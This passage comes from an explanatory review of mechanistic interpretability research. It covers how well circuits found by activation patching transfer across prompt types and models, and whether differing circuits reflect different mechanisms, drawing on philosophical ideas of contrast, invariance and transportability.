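With matched pairs, the circuit instead output the giver's name in all ten of the worst cases listed, as in "Steven gave a kiss to Steven". Seven of the ten involved a kiss or a necklace, two of the eight possible objects. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped the freely paired prompts by object, kisses and necklaces again had especially high extreme scores. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but did not test this. Basketballs also appear among the worst cases in both experiments. In three of the ten matched cases, the counterfactual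 also contains the giver's name, which should be rare if names are drawn at random from a long list. Those three failures may have more to do with the replacement activations than with romance.

The docstring failures also depended on the counterfactual. Seven of the ten worst free pairs used the same counterfactual, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit answered "file" each time, although the clean prompt had no such parameter. With matched pairs, it mostly gave a parameter that had already appeared in the clean prompt. Unlike with IOI, the researchers couldn't confirm any pattern among the prompts that failed.

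The greater-than circuit performed much better. Its top answer matched the model's even on the ten free pairs with the largest divergence. Most of those pairs combined a late year such as 1694, for which few endings are valid, with a counterfactual year ending in 01, for which nearly all are.

How many prompts does a worst-case test need? To estimate an upper bound on the p-th percentile from n independent draws, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso sort the draws and take a value slightly further up the list, at position ⌈(p + ε)n⌉. The probability that this value really is an upper bound is

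F(⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p)

where F is the cumulative binomial distribution. The bound fails only if at least ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ draws fall below the true percentile. With p = 0.99 and ε = 0.005, 1,049 draws are enough for a 95% chance of a valid bound. Their million pairs reuse the same prompts and so aren't independent, and they suggest treating them as 1,000 draws. A bound on the 99th percentile also leaves the worst 1% of cases unlimited, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use a circuit as a safety guarantee.

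### Other versions of the same task

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, measures transfer by dividing a circuit's faithfulness on the new prompts by its faithfulness on the old ones:

T = F_target / F_source

Using the simpler ratios from the IOI table, T is 1.29 / 0.90 = 1.43 for DoubleIO and 2.59 / 0.90 = 2.88 for TripleIO. Readers who assume a higher T means better transfer would conclude that the circuit had improved. Reporting the model's and circuit's scores separately avoids this mistake.

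*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* instead counts a transfer as failed if the circuit does clearly worse than one found on the new prompts, after allowing for noise. Of 136 pairs of task variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and seven in neither.

One of the largest failures to transfer came from a task in which the prompt lists eight objects in lettered boxes and asks what one box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The model itself answered 96% of questions about the first box correctly and 99% of those about the seventh, so the drop is unlikely to come from the model getting worse towards the end of the list. The circuit seems to lack something required for later boxes. By contrast, circuits for continuing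 repeated sequences transferred in both directions in every comparison.

The same study tested an IOI variant that, like DoubleIO, mentions the indirect object again before the final sentence. GPT-2 small's accuracy fell from about 99% on ordinary IOI prompts to 68% on this variant, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stayed at nearly 100%. So these larger models don't share the weakness that Nainani and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, though they may rely on different heads.

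Changing only the words can have a milder effect. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested their sequence-copying circuits on words that were rarer or more common than the ones used in the search. This table shows the accuracy of circuits found on one group of words when they ran on the other:

| Model | Rarer to more common | More common to rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 43% | 29% |
| Pythia-160m | 92% | 86% |
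| Pythia-410m | 97% | 92% |
| Pythia-1b | 93% | 83% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 92% | 72% |

The four larger models were at least 93% accurate on every group of words, so the 72% in the last row reflects a shortfall in the circuit. Pythia-70m itself was only 30% accurate on its rarer test words, so its low scores are weak evidence about transfer.

Circuit size may explain why circuits transfer better in one direction than the other. In the four larger models, circuits found on rarer words had more edges and contained most of the edges in circuits found on more common words. On subject–verb agreement, where circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger, transfer was better in the opposite direction in four of the five models.

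Tests on less controlled text are rarer. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) used a purpose-built set of prompts to find circuits for answering from a supplied passage. The researchers then ablated these circuits while the models answered questions from existing datasets, including Natural Questions and HotPotQA. Accuracy fell much further than when they ablated a random circuit. The circuits evidently matter outside the prompts used to find them, but this doesn't show that they are sufficient there or work in the same way.

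Sufficiency scores on varied questions also need a baseline. *Query Circuits* (2025) looks for a circuit behind the answer to an individual question. Random circuits in that paper scored about 0.1 to 0.2, rather than 0, on two sets of exam-style questions, MMLU and ARC Challenge. A transferred circuit that scored 0.2 on those questions might therefore be no better than a random one.

### When the model can no longer do the task

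A model's accuracy on the same arithmetic problems can change with their format. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 2,000 problems in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English words, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian. A digit circuit that kept producing right answers on the Italian problems would be a poor description of these models, because most of them get nearly all of those problems wrong.

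They therefore asked how far each model still *used* its digit circuit. They made the counterfactual prompts by swapping plus and minus signs, so "44 + 22 =" became "44 − 22 =". Their metric compared the model's own answers to the two prompts. The usual metric compares the two correct answers, which would locate units that favour an answer the model may never give. They then scored every MLP unit with a gradient approximation to patching and defined the digit circuit as the top 1% of units on digit problems.

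For each word problem, they added up the scores of the units in the digit circuit. The total tended to be higher for problems that the model solved. This correlation was statistically significant in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and nine for Italian, with a median of 0.38 in English. Models almost always got the answer wrong when they hardly used the circuit, but heavy use did not guarantee a right answer. Direct patching of the units supported the result from the approximation.

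In Llama-3.1-8B, the model's uncertainty about the next token explained about as much of the variation in correctness as the circuit did in English (11.9% against 11.0%) and far more in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%). The circuit still added information beyond uncertainty in all three languages, and it gives a possible reason for the errors, which uncertainty alone doesn't. It isn't known what the shared units compute, so a model could use the same units in both formats without following the same procedure.

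### Heads that drive the answer and heads that track the concept

The same heads can also remain important across formats while the information they carry changes. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied this in *in-context learning*, where a model infers a task from examples in the prompt. For instance, after "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", it should give the opposite of "clean". They used seven such concepts, including antonyms, synonyms and plurals, each in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice. The models were two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

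They selected heads in two ways:

- *Patching* finds heads that affect the answer. The counterfactual breaks the relation in the examples, as in "house → cold, eagle → small". The researchers replaced one head's activation with its average over intact prompts, and measured the rise in the right answer's probability. Adding up the outputs of the top heads gives a *function vector*.
- *Representational similarity analysis* finds heads whose activations track the concept. For each head, the researchers measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, then correlated those similarities with whether the two prompts shared a concept, whatever their format. The outputs of the top heads add up to a *concept vector*.

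The top five heads from the two methods didn't overlap in any of the four models. The top 100 shared between 6 and 39 heads, depending on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B they shared 28, while two random sets of 100 would share about 10, so the two rankings are related even though their top heads differ.

Opiełka and colleagues tested how the vectors transfer by writing prompts with three examples of one concept followed by two English–French translations, then trying to steer the model back to the first concept. The table shows the largest changes in probability, in percentage points, for one antonym prompt in Llama 3.1 70B. The last word of the prompt was "salty" and the intended answer was "sweet".

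| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | Starts of French words, +31 and +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector works best when the source and target prompts have the same format, but it also transfers the language or layout of its source. Antonyms are a favourable example for both vectors, since the researchers tuned the steering strength and the number of heads on antonym prompts. For the other concepts, function vectors usually had a larger effect within a format, while concept vectors usually had a more consistent effect across formats. Concept vectors from English prompts could steer a Spanish prompt towards a Spanish antonym.

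Patching between formats didn't change which heads ranked highest. In Llama 3.1 70B, every combination of source and target format recovered at least one of the top five function-vector heads and none of the top five concept heads. Effects reached 0.41 between the open-ended formats but were no more than 0.02 when the target was multiple choice, so the ranking for that target has little support.

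Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the most abstract representations don't drive the answer. Their experiments support this for heads that can restore a task on their own. But they denoised one head at a time, which can miss heads that restore the task only when patched together (an AND gate). They suggest that the concept heads might detect the task for the function-vector heads to carry out, or might be a backup. Ablating the concept heads, with the function-vector heads intact and with them ablated too, would help distinguish these possibilities.

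## When different prompts yield different circuits, are the mechanisms different?

Researchers can search for a new circuit on each kind of prompt and compare the results, instead of testing one circuit on new prompts. Two circuits can differ in nearly half their edges and still work on each other's prompts, so different edges don't by themselves show that the model uses different mechanisms. For example, GPT-2 small might complete "John and Mary went to the store" through one set of edges and "Mary and John went to the store" through another without having two ways of doing IOI. Some recent studies do infer different mechanisms from this kind of difference.

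### One circuit for every prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. Their method, ACC++, needs only one run of the model and no counterfactual, so the choice of a second prompt can't affect the result. It explains a head's attention by splitting up the score that the head computes, before softmax, for attending from token d to token s:

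score(d, s) = Σ σ_k × (x_d · u_k) × (v_k · x_s), summed over k

Here x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two tokens, and the head's weights determine the number σ_k and the directions u_k and v_k. Each k is a separate channel that pairs a direction the head reads at d with a direction it reads at s. Because the residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, the score is exactly the sum of contributions, one for each earlier component and channel. Franco and colleagues estimate how much each contribution affects the attention weight, then remove the largest until the weight falls below a threshold. They call the removed contributions *signals*. They then repeat the procedure for each earlier head that sent a signal, which gives a circuit whose edges record the channel as well as the two components.

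They built 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders (ABBA and BABA), and clustered the circuits by their Jaccard overlap. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly by name order, with no clear grouping by wording. Pythia-160M's circuits grouped by wording, with little grouping by name order. In Gemma-2-2B, neither factor separated the circuits sharply. The groups were clearest when the comparison distinguished edges by channel and least clear when it considered only components, so part of the difference lies in what the same components send to each other.

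For example, head 9.9, one of the Name Movers, appears in typical circuits for both orders, but the signals it receives at the final token in the two orders have a negative cosine similarity. Franco and colleagues used a language model to label the signals. On a BABA prompt with the names Jack and Kelly, four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair, and head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", so head 9.9 attends to "Kelly". On an ABBA prompt, the answer comes first, and the labels describe vaguer cues, such as a token in a structure that repeats an earlier one. Franco and colleagues conclude that the same head takes part in two different ways of finding the name.

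A single mechanism could also produce the negative similarity. The S-Inhibition heads, which include 8.6, carry the position where the repeated name first appears. That position is the first name in BABA and the second in ABBA. If the model encodes it along one direction, with a positive value for one order and a negative value for the other, the two signals will point in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues' patching results favour this explanation. Activations from the opposite order made the model score the wrong name above the correct one, so the later heads could evidently use them.

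One shared position code would not explain everything in the traces. The signals that head 9.9 receives at the names themselves have a similarity near zero, and the "second item" label appears only for BABA. But the labels are weak evidence, because only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a label that fit the signal's strongest examples reliably better than it fit random text. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive.

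The clusters in Pythia-160M are even weaker evidence for separate mechanisms. Franco and colleagues compared a typical circuit for prompts containing "were working at the" with one for prompts containing "were commuting to the". Most of the signals matched, usually in the same heads, so this looks like one mechanism with an added step. The main difference was that the second wording contains an extra "to", and head 4.5 helps to distinguish it from the "to" that introduces the recipient.

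They found a similar mixture in mGPT, a multilingual model. Its IOI circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, although circuits for different languages shared most of their components.

### Agreement templates with almost no edges in common

Wu and colleagues, in their study of variance in circuit discovery, report a sharper split between prompt templates. They used CEAP to find a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts from different templates, with enough edges to bring average unfaithfulness below 0.2. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

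The overlap within groups makes it unlikely that the search was picking edges at random. In IOI, the circuits also depended on the template, but the average unfaithfulness stayed above 0.2 even with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model.

However, these templates differ in the position of the changed words as well as in wording. In one pair of prompts, "The teachers the parents" becomes "The teachers the parent", so only the last word changes. In another, "The senators like to watch television shows and" becomes "The senator likes to watch television shows and", so the change comes near the start. The final position in the first pair already holds the word that determines the verb, while in the second pair attention has to carry the subject's number to the end. Different edges should therefore matter for these two pairs even if the model has only one way of handling agreement. Position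 may not explain the difference between the two groups, but researchers would have to match it before attributing that difference to wording.

Wu and colleagues used these two prompts to test whether one circuit could replace the other. The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126, which means they shared 164 edges, about ten times as many as random circuits of the same sizes would. The scores below are the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones. (The paper's table prints the second pair of prompts in reverse, but its text makes clear that the clean prompt calls for a plural verb.)

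| Clean prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| "The teachers the parents" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The circuit for the teachers prompt transfers fairly well to the senators prompt, but the senators circuit fails on the teachers prompt, where its score is negative. Wu and colleagues interpret the negative score as the circuit pushing the model towards singular verbs. But a circuit that did nothing could also score below zero, because every edge outside it carries activations from the counterfactual prompt, which calls for a singular verb. The score of the counterfactual run would show which explanation is right, but they don't report it. The test therefore shows that transfer fails in one direction for one pair of prompts.

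Wu and colleagues conclude that models use redundant algorithms for a single task, but a comparison of edges can't support a claim that strong. They also conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express the task in endless templates. This is more convincing, since any untested template may need another edge.

They also tested whether training a model with most of its weights fixed at zero would make templates share one circuit, since such training tends to produce smaller circuits. They studied models trained on computer code, using tasks about closing quotation marks and about Python's "else" and "elif". The dense and sparse models closest in overall performance were a dense model and one with 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million. The average overlap between templates was 0.37 in the dense model and 0.31 in the sparse one for quotation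 marks, and 0.39 in both for "else" and "elif". Overlap did rise across increasingly sparse models, but so did the overlap between the two tasks, so the sparsest models may simply reuse more of their parts regardless of the task.

### Why paraphrasing seemed to change so little

Méloux and colleagues found an average Jaccard index of 0.80 when they paraphrased prompts. Their experiment differs in almost every respect from the work that found an overlap near zero, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

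| | Near-zero overlap | Overlap of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Wu and colleagues | Méloux and colleagues |
| Task | Subject–verb agreement | IOI and greater-than |
| Change to the prompts | Different sentence constructions | Paraphrases |
| Each circuit comes from | One prompt | A dataset of prompts |
| Circuit size | Large enough for low average unfaithfulness | Often only a few dozen edges or fewer |

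The difference in tasks is enough to rule out a direct comparison. Wu and colleagues found the most extreme split on subject–verb agreement, which Méloux and colleagues left out of the paraphrase experiment because its prompts were so simple.

Averaging over a dataset can also hide differences between templates. Suppose the model uses edges A and B for one template, and A and C for another. Circuits for single prompts from the two templates share one edge out of three, an index of 0.33. If two datasets each contain equal numbers of both templates, their average scores are the same, and so are their circuits, giving an index of 1. Dataset-level circuits can be stable even when circuits for individual prompts are not, as long as the datasets have similar mixes of templates.

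The effect of circuit size is harder to predict. A small circuit may include only the strongest edges, which many templates could share, while a larger one also includes weaker edges that vary. But each replaced edge lowers a small circuit's index more. A fair comparison would use the same task, build one dataset-level circuit per template, and keep the same number of edges in each.

### Changing only how common the words are

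In the sequence-copying experiments described earlier, Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the template fixed and varied only how often the words appeared in Pythia's training data. They sorted words into four frequency bands, matched for length, and added a control that mixed the bands in their natural proportions. For each of five models and five conditions, they drew three separate datasets and ran ACDC on each, which gave 75 circuits.

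The repeated draws are the most useful part of this design because they show how much circuits differ when the kind of prompt stays the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran every circuit on the test prompts of every condition. This gives a five-by-five *transfer matrix* for each model, with a row for each circuit's original condition and a column for each test condition. If each frequency had its own mechanism, accuracy would be high on the diagonal and low elsewhere. The last two columns of the table give the average accuracy on and off the diagonal.

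| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found at different word frequencies overlap by 0.366, only slightly less than the 0.385 overlap between circuits from two draws at the same frequency. The low overlap between frequencies is therefore little evidence of specialization. The gap is statistically reliable in every model, so frequency does influence which edges the search selects, but it barely affects which words the circuits work on. The averages hide the asymmetry between rarer and more common words described earlier.

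Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern *phantom specialization*, meaning that circuits differ in structure without a corresponding difference in function. To test it further, they started with the edges found in all five conditions, added one condition's own edges, and measured the gain in accuracy. *Transfer efficiency* is the average gain on the other conditions divided by the gain on the condition the added edges came from. A value of 1 means the added edges help the other conditions as much, on average, as their own, and a value near 0 means they help only their own. In Pythia-1.4b, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the edges' own condition and by an average of 73.3 on the others, an efficiency of 0.97. The lowest value for any model was 0.81, in Pythia-70m.

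The test seems to have added every edge outside the five-condition core, including many that several conditions share, although the paper describes the added edges as found in only one condition. In the condition they came from, the added edges close the whole gap between the core and the complete circuit, yet the paper separately reports that edges found in only one condition close almost none of it. The test therefore nearly restates the transfer matrix. The better evidence against specialization is that edges unique to one condition add so little, and that only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three draws.

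A looser core, made of edges found in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of the gap in the four larger models. The strict core, made of edges found in all five, does poorly on its own in Pythia-1.4b, as the 85-point evaluation gap showed. But it contains the heads that researchers already associate with copying. In Pythia-1.4b, it includes all 25 heads that attend from the final position to the word they should copy.

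Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran an *interchange test*, which doesn't use the circuits. They copied the residual stream at the final position from a run on a prompt in one frequency band into a run on a prompt in another, and counted how often the model gave the first prompt's answer. At the best layer, this happened at least 94% of the time in the four larger models, and mixing bands changed the rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

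They interpret this as causal evidence that the representations are interchangeable, but it is only weak evidence about how the model produced them. The best layer was the last one in three of the models and the third from last in the other two. By then the stream probably contains the answer, so moving the answer from one run to another would succeed even if a different mechanism had computed it in each run. A cross-band test at the layers where the copying heads exchange information would be more informative.

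### Would these tests notice two mechanisms?

A finding of no difference is only useful if the method can detect real differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules and a cue at the start of the prompt. With one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy the token after it. With the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorized in training. Two prompts that differed only in the cue could have different answers.

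Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorized rule, and removing the MLP blocks had the opposite effect. These results showed, independently of any circuit search, that the two rules depended on different components.

The same search and transfer tests then gave a very different result from the frequency study:

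| Comparison | Jaccard index | Accuracy after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Different draws, same rule | 0.79 | 99.9% |
| Different rules | 0.21 | 57.7% |

Guessing between the two rules' answers would give about 50%, so the circuits for one rule were nearly useless for the other. Circuits of this size would have an overlap of about 0.14 by chance.

The control shows that the tests can detect two mechanisms when one relies on attention and the other on MLP blocks. Most real cases are probably less clear-cut. The tests could still miss two mechanisms that use most of the same heads, or the same edges at different tokens. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the bands differ slightly in how the importance of shared edges is spread across token positions.

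They also repeated the main experiment on subject–verb agreement, again varying only word frequency. Every prompt had a subject followed by a noun of the opposite number, and the model had to choose between "is" and "are". Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated draws, and edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model. A circuit's advantage on its own band was between 0.2 and 1.9 percentage points.

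This result is compatible with the near-zero overlap that Wu and colleagues found on the same task. They changed the sentence construction, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues kept one construction and changed the nouns. GPT-2 small and the Pythia models may also behave differently, but both findings could hold in a single model.

### How small a difference could they miss?

In the copying experiment, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The measured advantage was 1.6 to 2.9 points and was statistically significant in all five models. The main results therefore include a small frequency-specific effect, which Bayat Makou and colleagues have to explain before they can say they found no reliable evidence of specialization.

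They attribute it to resample ablation, because it disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros. But in the three largest models, zero ablation damaged the circuits so much that the added edges raised accuracy by less than half a point on any condition, which is too little to compare. Only Pythia-160m gives useful evidence. There, the added edges raised accuracy by 12.7 points on both their home condition and the others.

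The mean ablation results are also inconclusive. The advantage was no longer statistically significant because the estimates were less precise, even though in the three largest models it was two to four times larger than under resample ablation. A specialized component remains possible, but it would be small compared with the 45 to 76 points that the same edges add in those models.

The agreement experiment had even less power. Its three draws and three length-matched bands allow only 216 ways to reassign the labels within draws, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/216. Pythia-410m reached that minimum and was the only model whose advantage remained significant after correction for testing five models.

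Frequency did have one clear effect, on how late predictions settled. Bayat Makou and colleagues decoded the residual stream after each layer and found that predictions settled at 78% to 90% of the model's depth for rare words, compared with 61% to 72% for common ones. The cause is unknown, but the difference shows that a model can process two kinds of prompt differently even when the same edges work for both.

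### Several circuits for the same prompts

The same prompts can also yield different circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched repeatedly for IOI circuits in GPT-2, penalizing each new search for reusing edges from earlier ones. Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96, a Jaccard index of 0.041. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt. Removing either circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly below chance.

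When the researchers extended the search to 20 circuits, the set of edges shared by all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with only three edges, and could still find good circuits after excluding any one of the three. They conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways to implement a task, not *the* mechanism.

If two circuits for the same prompts can be almost completely different, then low overlap between circuits for different prompts doesn't by itself show that the model has changed its method. But this search was designed to find alternative circuits, so its result doesn't explain why an ordinary search would consistently choose one set of edges for some agreement templates and another set for the rest.

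It is also unclear whether GPT-2 normally uses each of these circuits. The search optimizes the choice of edges until the remaining network solves the task with everything else set to zero. It could therefore assemble a working route from parts that play little role in the intact model, much as optimized directions can exploit dormant pathways. Perfect accuracy doesn't rule this out, because it requires only that the correct name score highest, not that the circuit reproduce the model's logits. Removing a circuit of over 1,000 edges could also break the task by damaging other routes.

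### Identical text with different internal activity

Evidence for different mechanisms is more suggestive when the model's internal behaviour differs in several ways. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, studied why language models sometimes repeat a phrase endlessly. They gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of ordinary sentences and always took the most likely next token. About 82% of the prompts led to repetition. For each repeated phrase, they then made a second prompt that contained the phrase twice, which led the model to continue the pattern. The two prompts therefore produced the same repeated tokens.

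The model gave the repeated tokens a high probability almost from the start when they followed natural text. When they followed the prompt that contained the phrase twice, the probability began much lower and rose over the first few repetitions.

Mahaut and Franzon also estimated how strongly each head in Pythia-1.4b promoted the next repeated token over the most likely alternative. Heads 4.4 and 9.9 (unrelated to the GPT-2 head with the same number) contributed to repetition after both natural text and the doubled phrase. Head 8.12 promoted repetition after natural text but counteracted it after the doubled phrase, while head 10.2 was strongly active only after the doubled phrase. After natural text, many heads each contributed a little and none strongly counteracted repetition, whereas a few heads did so after the doubled phrase.

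The shared heads peaked about two repetitions later when the repetition followed natural text. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that something else starts the repetition, and that the ordinary copying mechanism contributes once the text contains a pattern to copy. If so, the repetition would start differently but be sustained by partly shared mechanisms.

Bayat Makou and colleagues cite this as an example of genuine specialization, but the evidence is indirect. Mahaut and Franzon trained a linear map to translate each head's output into token predictions. This measures which tokens a head appears to promote, but doesn't show that the model depends on that head. They did not test whether removing head 8.12 stops natural repetition while leaving the other kind intact.

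### What would show two mechanisms?

The studies disagree more about what a difference between circuits means than about their data. They varied different experimental factors, and most did not test whether the circuits can replace each other.

| Study | What varied | Difference found | Test of function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franco and colleagues | Name order and wording | Signals between heads | Removing signals, but no transfer between circuits |
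| Wu and colleagues | Sentence template | Edges | One pair of prompts, which failed in one direction |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | Edges, hardly more than between repeated draws | Full transfer matrix, mostly successful |
| *All Circuits Lead to Rome* | Nothing; penalized overlap | Edges | Both circuits solve the same task |
| Mahaut and Franzon | Source of the repetition | Confidence and head contributions | None by patching |

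The mechanism seems to stay largely intact when a prompt's words change within a fixed structure, but the failed transfer between boxes in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suggests that changing the structure can alter it more.

A failed transfer can have several explanations. If circuit A works on B's prompts but circuit B fails on A's, A may contain everything in B plus an extra step, as the larger circuits for rare words do. If both fail, either the mechanisms differ or both circuits are incomplete. Testing each circuit on repeated draws of its own kind of prompt helps distinguish these cases, because a circuit that fails there too is probably just a poor one.

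The most convincing result would be a *double dissociation*, like the one in the two-rule models. Removing the parts specific to A should damage the behaviour on A's prompts but not on B's, and removing the parts specific to B should do the reverse. The result should hold for more than one replacement value, since the small frequency effect seemed to appear under some ablations but not others. Researchers would also have to check for backup components.

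Interchange tests partway through the computation can show whether two signals are different codes or different values of the same code. In GPT-2 small, a researcher could swap the signals that mark the second name on BABA prompts with the corresponding signals on ABBA prompts. If head 9.9 then attends to the wrong name, as the S-Inhibition results suggest it would, both name orders probably use the same position code. If the swap has no effect, but removing the signals from their original prompts breaks the task only for that name order, the case for two mechanisms would be much stronger.

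## When can a patching result be called the model's mechanism?

Researchers often sum up a patching study with a claim like "These heads perform the IOI task." They might write this after patching one pair of prompts or after testing a whole circuit on thousands. The table gives four versions of the claim, from weakest to strongest. Each version requires the assumptions and evidence in the rows above it as well as its own.

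| Claim | Added assumption | Added evidence | The IOI sentence, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on one prompt pair | The patch changes only what the researcher meant to change | One patched run | "On this prompt, giving the S-Inhibition heads their activations from that prompt lowers the logit difference from *a* to *b*." |
| Average effect on a template set | The sampled prompts represent the set | Many pairs, with the spread and the result for each template | "On these templates, patching the S-Inhibition heads from prompts with the repeated name's position reversed lowers GPT-2 small's mean logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99." |
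| Circuit for a task | The listed parts are enough without the rest | Joint ablation of everything else, on prompts that the search did not use | "On these templates, 26 heads and all the MLP blocks keep 87% of the mean logit difference when ABC averages replace everything else." |
| The model's mechanism | The model takes the same steps on every prompt the claim covers | Tests of each step on new kinds of prompt, with predictions made in advance, and a search for alternatives | "When one of two names in an English sentence repeats, GPT-2 small marks where the repeated name first stood and uses the mark to attend to the other name." |

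Calling a circuit a mechanism is the hardest step to justify, because a highly faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrated this with a dataset that mixed two tasks, addition and recalling what a lettered box contains. The researchers searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping the top 5% of edges each time, and measured each circuit's faithfulness on new prompts.

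| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task's prompts, but the circuit found on the mixture does both tasks at least as well as the single-task circuits do. Of the mixture circuit's edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit and 2% in neither. Someone who took the mixture for a single task would have found one faithful circuit and no sign of a second mechanism. The same could happen with a dataset that everyone treats as one task, such as IOI.

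### Contrast, invariance and transport

Philosophers and statisticians have worked on similar problems for decades, and three of their ideas help to say what a patching result supports.

The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in 1990 that many explanations answer a *contrastive* question, "Why P rather than Q?" A good answer cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the case where Q did not happen. A standard example is paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in few of them. Syphilis explains why Jones developed paresis rather than Smith, who never had syphilis, but not why Jones developed it rather than Doe, who also had syphilis.

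Activation patching is used to find what makes a model behave differently on a prompt than on its counterfactual. Using a logit difference as the metric adds a second contrast, between two answers such as "Mary" and "John", and a complete claim about the mechanism includes both contrasts.

The labels researchers give to components also depend on the contrast. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of a feature that seems to represent honesty. If the honest texts in the comparison are also the formal ones, the same data would support the label "formality". They recommend testing the label with several contrast sets, including some that separate honesty from formality.

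*Invariance* concerns how far a causal relationship holds. In his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, the philosopher James Woodward argued that a relationship is explanatory if it still holds under some range of interventions on its variables. The range can be limited. For example, Hooke's law, by which a spring's force is proportional to its extension, correctly predicts the effect of stretching the spring further, but only until the spring deforms.

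The formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to the effects of position and name in the S-Inhibition heads is a relationship of this kind. It can be a good explanation within its range even if it fails elsewhere, but the researcher has to find out where it stops working.

Invariance also helps us choose between two descriptions of the same heads. On DoubleIO prompts, the rule "discard any name that occurs twice" gives no answer, but "steer attention away from names marked as repeated" still seems to describe the S-Inhibition heads. The second description covers more prompts, so it is the better candidate for a mechanism.

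Woodward also required that an intervention on a variable affect the outcome only through that variable. A patch that switches on a dormant pathway breaks this condition, even if it changes the answer exactly as predicted.

*Transportability* is about when a causal result from one population carries over to another. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim explain it with a drug trial in Los Angeles whose results a doctor wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If the drug has the same effect on people of a given age in both cities, the doctor can reweight the results:

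P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

do(x) means giving the treatment x, y is the outcome and z is age. P refers to Los Angeles and P* to New York. Only the age distribution has to come from New York, and the rest comes from the trial. The formula fails if the cities differ in something else that alters the drug's effect, such as diet, or if New York has an age group that the trial never included.

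For patching, the populations are two sets of prompts and z is the kind of prompt. Suppose that patching a head changes the logit difference by −2.0 on ABBA prompts and −0.5 on BABA prompts. On a dataset with equal numbers of each, the average change is −1.25. On text where 90% of the sentences are BABA, the average should be 0.1 × (−2.0) + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.65, if nothing else about the text matters and the counterfactuals differ from the clean prompts in the same way.

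Patching has an advantage over the drug trial because the model has the same weights on both sets of prompts, so any change in a head's effect must come from the prompts or the replacement activations. But a researcher can't list every property of a prompt that might alter the effect. Name order mattered in GPT-2 small, wording mattered more in Pythia-160M, and the number of repeated names also mattered when someone tested it. Reweighting ordinary IOI results could not have predicted the DoubleIO results, because the original dataset had no prompts of that kind. A claim about a different model has even less support, since the weights differ too.

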